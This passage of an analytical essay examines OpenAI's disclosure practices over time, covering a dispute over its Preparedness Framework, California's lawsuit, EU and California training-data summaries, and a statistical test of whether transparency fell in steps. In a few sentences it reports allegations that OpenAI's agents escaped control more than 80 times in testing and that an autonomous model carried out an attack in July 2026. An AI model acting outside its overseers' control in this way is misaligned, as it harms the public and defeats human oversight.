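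OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model was High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

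The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, since the guidelines for High capability in cybersecurity don't make autonomy a condition. The framework's two tables on these safeguards are hard to reconcile, but a company that finds its own rule ambiguous should clarify it before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the rule ambiguous.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but was treating it as High because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy either and relied on indirect ones, but it took the lack of evidence there as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have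 applied them.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. Its system card may have met the Act's publication requirements. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which also depends on how widely staff were using the model internally and what protections they had. Outsiders couldn't see either of these.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and there seems to have been no official decision on the complaint. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston raised the issue again, arguing that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and that OpenAI's earlier excuse therefore no longer worked. But Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, now described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, and OpenAI had by then published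 its separate legal framework.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state had served the company with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

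The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict safeguards and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. If a court agrees, breaking a voluntary promise could have legal consequences even when no AI law requires the company to keep it. That might make companies more honest, but might also lead them to promise less.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and was working constructively with the Attorney General. The court hasn't yet tested either side's account.

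### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 under today's rules

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card 87 days after the model's launch and never published one for GPT-4.1. Both launches came before the laws took effect, so neither broke them. The table shows how the laws would apply to the same conduct now.

| Rule | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Probably covered, but no deadline to miss | Not covered |
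| Seoul commitments | Covered, but no deadline to miss | Probably not covered |
| California Act | A breach only above 10²⁶ operations | A breach only above 10²⁶ operations |
| EU Code | A breach if the AI Office got no report by launch | The same, unless the model was "similarly safe" |
| Frontier Governance Framework | A breach if the model was covered | A breach if the model was covered |

The California threshold probably excludes both models. It is almost five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI sold both as cheaper alternatives to larger models. But releasing a newer and much larger model without a risk report would be a clear violation.

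The EU threshold is more likely to include them, since Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about twice that threshold. For GPT-4o, a confidential report on launch day could satisfy the Code even if the public waited 87 days for a summary. OpenAI would still have broken its own framework's promise to publish details at launch.

For GPT-4.1, OpenAI might use the Code's exception for similarly safe models, which allows less work if a new model does no better on relevant tests than one the company has already assessed fully. GPT-4o wouldn't work as the comparison, because GPT-4.1 beat it at nearly everything. o3 would be a better choice, but OpenAI released it two days after GPT-4.1. The launch post for GPT-4.1 wouldn't count as "other reporting" either, because it contained capability test scores but no assessment of severe risks.

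All these answers depend on training compute, which determines who must report on risk under these laws and which OpenAI doesn't publish. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could settle whether a given model is covered in Europe. In California, an outsider who notices a missing report has to estimate the model's training compute to judge whether the law required one.

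### Which items the law reaches

Here is how the rules apply to the seven-item checklist, for a large new model that they cover.

| Item | Public in California | Public in the EU | For EU regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | No | No | No general duty to supply them |
| Architecture and size | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | General summary, under a separate law | Summary on the official template | More detail |
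| Training compute and hardware | No | No | Compute |
| Capability results | Only in the summary of risk assessments | Only in the risk summary, if one is necessary | Yes |
| Risk tests and safeguards | Summary | Summary, if necessary | Full report |
| Timing | Risk report by launch | Data summary by launch; no fixed date for the risk summary | Full report by launch |

Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems of any size to post a general description of their training data.

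Training data is the only technical item on which the law could noticeably raise OpenAI's score. A properly completed EU summary, with named datasets and websites, would earn 1 point, the same as GPT-3. OpenAI's main models have scored 0 on this item since GPT-3.5. OpenAI can still choose whether to publish architecture, size and compute, although it now has to document them for the AI Office.

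## Testing for steps against steady decline

If disclosure fell in steps, it would drop soon after a transition and change little until the next one, whereas a steady decline would show a small loss at most launches. A single measure of openness would obscure the separate trends in technical and risk disclosure if they moved in different directions.

These predictions overlap, because a company that discloses slightly less at every launch will also disclose slightly less after each transition. Only a drop that is clearly larger than the others and comes soon after a transition favors steps over steady decline.

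### The completed table

Technical disclosure is out of 8 and every other item is out of 2. The "Risk tests" column is the measure of risk disclosure.

| Model | Transition since the previous model | Weights | Architecture | Data | Compute | Technical disclosure | Capability results | Risk tests | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **6** | 2 | **1** | 1 |
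| GPT-3 | March 2019, capped-profit company; July 2019, Microsoft | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **4** | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| ChatGPT | None on the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| GPT-4 | January 2023, Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| GPT-4o | November 2023, board crisis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | **2** | 1 |
| o1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | **2** | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | December 2024, plan announced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | **2** | 2 |
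| o3 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | **2** | 2 |
| GPT-5 | May 2025, plan revised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | **2** | 2 |

The table leaves out GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3. It would get 0 for technical disclosure and 1 for risk tests.

GPT-4o and later models score 2 for risk tests because their system cards report methods, measured results, and how well the models refuse dangerous requests. GPT-4o's 2 is the most generous, since METR and Apollo Research tested that model only after its release. If GPT-4o scored 1 instead, the improvement would come one model later, at o1.

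The same models score only 1 for capability results. OpenAI seems to have stopped publishing a general check for test questions in the training data after GPT-4. The board crisis probably didn't cause this drop, even though it falls in the same interval and so fits the step story, because other companies share the omission. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed the overlap between test questions and training data.

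### A cliff or a slope

Technical disclosure fell in three of the eight intervals between launches, rose in two and stayed the same in three. OpenAI lost 7 points, 4 of them between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Counted by launches, this looks like a sudden drop. No transition on the list falls between those two launches.

Measured against time, the score fell at a nearly constant rate until it reached zero. GPT-3 came out 483 days after GPT-2 and scored 2 points less, a drop of about 1.5 points a year. ChatGPT came out 902 days after GPT-3 and scored 4 points less, or about 1.6 points a year. Three scores on such a coarse scale could line up this way by chance. Still, the drop at ChatGPT may look sudden only because it launched almost two and a half years after GPT-3.

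After ChatGPT, the score can hardly distinguish steps from steady decline, because it was nearly always zero. It could fall in only three of the eight intervals, and it fell in all three. That favours steady decline a little, but the last fall, from GPT-4o to o1, was the loss of a single point that OpenAI had earned for a statement about GPT-4o's network, and it later earned a similar point for GPT-5's router. OpenAI's wording gives better evidence of steady decline, because it shows small losses that the score doesn't measure. Its descriptions of training data grew vaguer from GPT-4o to o3, and it stopped describing the stages of training.

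On the checklist, the best candidate for a step is the 2-point drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3, after OpenAI created its capped-profit company. But OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, eight months after it created that company and more than three months after Microsoft's first investment. It also published GPT-3's training compute, which it hadn't done for GPT-2. The score fell mostly because OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. The new structure may have led to that decision by bringing in investors who expected a product, but if so, the effect took more than a year to appear.

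### The chance of a coincidence

There are eight intervals between the nine models. The events of March 2019, January 2023 and November 2023 fall in three of them, so a single drop in disclosure placed at random would fall in the same interval as an event 3 times in 8. This result depends heavily on which events are counted.

| Events counted | Intervals with an event | Chance for one random drop | Chance if weighted by days |
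|---|---|---|---|
| Completed changes of legal form | 1 of 8 | 13% | 20% |
| March 2019, January 2023 and November 2023 | 3 of 8 | 38% | 43% |
| The same three and the announcements of December 2024 and May 2025 | 5 of 8 | 63% | 55% |
| All of these and Microsoft's 2021 investment | 6 of 8 | 75% | 93% |

The last column allows for the uneven intervals, which range from 48 to 902 days. If OpenAI changed its policy on a random day and the change showed at the next launch, the longest interval would be the most likely to contain it. That is the interval before ChatGPT, which makes up 38% of the whole period.

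There are arguments for several of these counts. The December 2024 announcement is a doubtful event because OpenAI never carried out the plan in that form. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had objected to the plan, found substantial improvements in the version that OpenAI completed nearly a year later. The funding round of late 2024 has a stronger claim because it put pressure on the company. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, the round's $6.6 billion would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business. The round falls in the same interval as the December announcement, so adding it to the full list does not change the chance, but adding it to the three main events makes the chance 4 in 8.

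Even a match would prove little. Suppose the step story guarantees that the drop lands beside one of the three main events, while pure chance puts it there 3 times in 8. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of the step story by

1 ÷ (3/8) ≈ 2.7

Someone who had given the story a 25% chance would now give it a little under 50%. If five intervals were eligible, a match would multiply the odds by only 1.6. A completed change of legal form leaves only one eligible interval, so a match there would be much more informative, multiplying the odds by 8.

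More drops also make a match easier to find. If two drops land at random in different intervals, the chance that at least one of them is beside one of the three main events is

1 − (5/8 × 4/7) ≈ 64%

In all these figures, a launch counts as following a transition if the transition happened at any time since the previous launch. That includes GPT-3, which came 15 months after OpenAI created its capped-profit company. Only GPT-4 (50 days) and GPT-4.5 (62 days) launched within 90 days of a transition, and technical disclosure did not fall at either launch.

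### If the main drop came with ChatGPT

The case for a step is strongest if the main drop in disclosure came with GPT-4, when OpenAI openly said it would withhold technical details. Microsoft's January 2023 investment falls in the same interval as that drop. The chance of such a match by coincidence is 3 in 8, so it is mild evidence for a step. The investment didn't change OpenAI's legal form, so the drop doesn't match a completed change of legal form.

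If the main drop came with ChatGPT, the match disappears, because none of the events in the first three rows of the chance table falls between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Adding Microsoft's 2021 investment to the three main events would restore a match, but half of the intervals, including the longest, would then be eligible. Weighted by days, the chance of a coincidence would be 81%.

ChatGPT was arguably a small variation on InstructGPT and doesn't belong in the series. Without it, eight models make seven intervals, and the whole loss of 4 points falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4, where it again matches the January 2023 investment. But this interval is 1,006 days long, and the investment came only 50 days before it ended. The match also depends on ignoring the GPT-3.5 models that came between the two papers.

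### What OpenAI's leaders expected

On 2 January 2016, 22 days after OpenAI announced its founding, Ilya Sutskever emailed other founders that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. Elon Musk replied "Yup" to the email, in which Sutskever also wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.

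OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed. In the body of its post, it ended the quotation just before a clause, reported by UPI (2024), in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

The email makes it harder to claim that OpenAI would have stayed open if it had remained a simple nonprofit. Before there was any investor to please, at least one leader already expected OpenAI to share less of its science later, and he valued openness partly because it helped with hiring. His remark in March 2023 that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong about open-sourcing seems odd in light of the email, because he had privately regarded full openness as temporary from the start.

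OpenAI publicly stated a similar expectation in its 2018 Charter, writing that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Much as it had expected, OpenAI went on to disclose less about technical details and more about risks.

However, the Charter is weaker evidence than the email for the claim that OpenAI's structure didn't matter. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company. An OpenAI timeline adds that Musk had already set up a public benefit corporation for this purpose that September. So by 2018, OpenAI's leaders knew that a structural change was likely, and they may have written the Charter's passage on publishing with future investors in mind.

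The Charter also gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, whereas Sutskever said competition was the main reason for the secrecy around GPT-4. On his blog, Boucher (2023) called competitive secrecy "literally an example of unduly concentrating power", which OpenAI had promised in the Charter to avoid.

Both documents suggest that OpenAI expected to become less open, but "planned" is too strong a word because neither sets a date or lists what OpenAI would stop publishing. OpenAI published the detailed GPT-3 paper two years after the Charter, and the design of gpt-oss in 2025, so any plan left plenty of room for decisions about individual models. The documents also don't show whether the decline would be steady or sudden, since a company that expects to become less open "as we get closer" could do so gradually or all at once when it decides it is close.

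### Technical and risk disclosure moved apart

From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the technical score fell from 6 to 1 and the score for risk tests rose from 1 to 2. The scale for risk tests has only three levels, so the one-point rise understates how much the documents grew. The 2025 transparency index is more detailed. The table shows the share of its points that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 earned in five areas, next to the average for all 13 companies.

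| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Training compute | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Information about the model | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 37% |

OpenAI did nearly twice as well as the average on risks and more than twice as well on safeguards, but got nothing for data properties, compute or the model itself. *AI Transparency Atlas* suggests how unusual this combination is. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, across 100 model cards, technical categories were present in more than 90%, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. It also found that, among recent documents from five leading developers, GPT-5's had the most extensive sections on safety tests. (A category can be present and still contain very little.)

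Anthropic's scores weaken the case that OpenAI's corporate transitions caused step changes in its disclosure. Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent to restructure and went through none of OpenAI's transitions, yet Wan and colleagues note that it earned points for disclosure on almost every question where OpenAI did. The pattern probably comes from something that affected both companies, such as competition at the frontier or a shared concern with severe risks.

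OpenAI's fall in the index wasn't unusually large either. It lost 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. The questions had changed, but OpenAI's transitions can't explain why other companies lost more.

### Before and after October 2025

OpenAI's recapitalization on 28 October 2025 looks like the best test of whether disclosure fell in steps, because it was a completed change to both the company's legal form and its investors' terms. GPT-5 came out before it, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and every later model came out after it.

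On training data, OpenAI disclosed more after the recapitalization than it had for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives:

- more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, more than 1 million hours of audio, and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video
- one named public dataset, Common Crawl
- the name of OpenAI's own web crawler and a collection period of roughly 2018 to August 2025
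- the families of OpenAI models that generated artificial training data, including GPT-5 and the o-series.

This barely earns a 1 for training data on the checklist, the first since GPT-3. A strict reader could give it 0, because OpenAI doesn't name any websites or licensing partners, or give each source's share of the data. In the summary, OpenAI also states that GPT-5.2 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which settles a question outsiders had tried to answer from indirect clues. It is therefore a little strange that the company documented the model's risks in an extension of GPT-5's card.

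The law is the obvious explanation for these summaries. In *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, OpenAI says that it publishes them "in accordance with our obligations" under the Act. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead suggest that the recapitalization made OpenAI more open.

The legal duties and the recapitalization arrived within five months of each other, and even GPT-5, the "before" model in this comparison, came out under the new European rules. OpenAI released only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between the recapitalization and the California laws of January 2026, and two closely related models are too few to show a trend.

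The dates of the summaries help separate the two causes. In December 2025, six weeks after the recapitalization, the European think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without the summaries that the Act requires. It suspected that each company was waiting for another to go first, since the authorities couldn't enforce the rules until August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and 231 days after the model reached the EU market.

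OpenAI may have first published the summary before that date. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is labelled version 1 and dated 29 July, but *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, covers a copy dated 26 June. OpenAI apparently revised the file without changing the version number. The earlier date still fits the approach of enforcement much better than it fits a restructuring eight months before.

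AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also found summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and other companies that had not just gone through OpenAI's recapitalization. This makes the law a convincing cause for this one item. AIAL found the summaries vague across the industry. It gave OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and noted that OpenAI had put it on a general help page, away from the model's other documents. AIAL found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the better-known GPT-5.6 Sol.

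California's training data law had a smaller effect. It requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems on a single page and says they used "trillions of tokens". It also says OpenAI first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, although OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 before then. OpenAI may mean only the systems the law covers, those available since January 2022.

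By September 2026, OpenAI's voluntary and legally required documents had moved in opposite directions. The system card for GPT-6 Astra continues the decline, as it is vaguer about the training data than GPT-5's. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the launch, improves on the disclosure for GPT-5 and has the same kind of detail as the summary for GPT-5.2. It gives a collection period that starts in March 2013, before OpenAI existed, so some of the data must have come from someone else's collection.

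Changes in risk disclosure are harder to attribute to a cause. The Astra card covers safeguards during internal use, which could reflect the new laws, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 or OpenAI's own priorities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models they use internally, both in system cards and in private reports under the laws of California, New York and the EU. A company could prepare the information for a regulator and then publish part of it because the work was already done. With no similar company outside these laws to compare OpenAI to, outsiders can't tell how much the recapitalization increased or reduced risk disclosure.

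### Separating the possible causes

Competition, copyright lawsuits and safety concerns all grew at about the same time as OpenAI's structure changed, so any of these could explain a drop in disclosure in the spring of 2023.

**Competition** should lead companies to withhold the most valuable details first, and its effect should weaken as a model becomes outdated. It should also affect rivals without OpenAI's history, as Anthropic's scores suggest. Wan and colleagues give large investments in computing as one reason for secrecy, but they doubt that industry-wide pressures are a sufficient explanation, because IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model. IBM may have had less to lose, though. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it wasn't competing to build the world's most capable model.

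Copyright gives a company a reason to hide its data sources but not its parameter count. gpt-oss fits this pattern, since OpenAI published the design and withheld the sources. The EU summaries fit it too, since AIAL found that no company had named the websites it crawled. Open Future argues that all the big developers probably use much the same public web data, so naming the sites would reveal no real trade secrets. If that is right, fear of lawsuits explains the missing names better than competition does. Anthropic, for example, settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

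Safety as a reason for secrecy should matter most for new methods and very capable models, and hardly at all for old ones. If safety and competition explain the secrecy, OpenAI should eventually be able to publish the size and training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It hasn't published either figure, although much stronger models have been available for years. That may be because nobody at OpenAI gains much from writing up an old model. If OpenAI did publish both figures and still withheld the data sources, copyright would look like the main reason for the remaining secrecy.

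**Structure** is the hardest cause to test from outside because the best evidence would be internal. The case for a step would be considerably stronger if a Microsoft contract restricted what OpenAI could publish, or if messages showed managers cutting details from the GPT-4 report at an investor's request. Evidence that OpenAI decided in 2021 or early 2022 not to write a paper on GPT-3.5 would count against the idea that the 2023 investment caused the secrecy. A lawsuit made the 2016 emails public, and further litigation may well produce documents from more relevant years.
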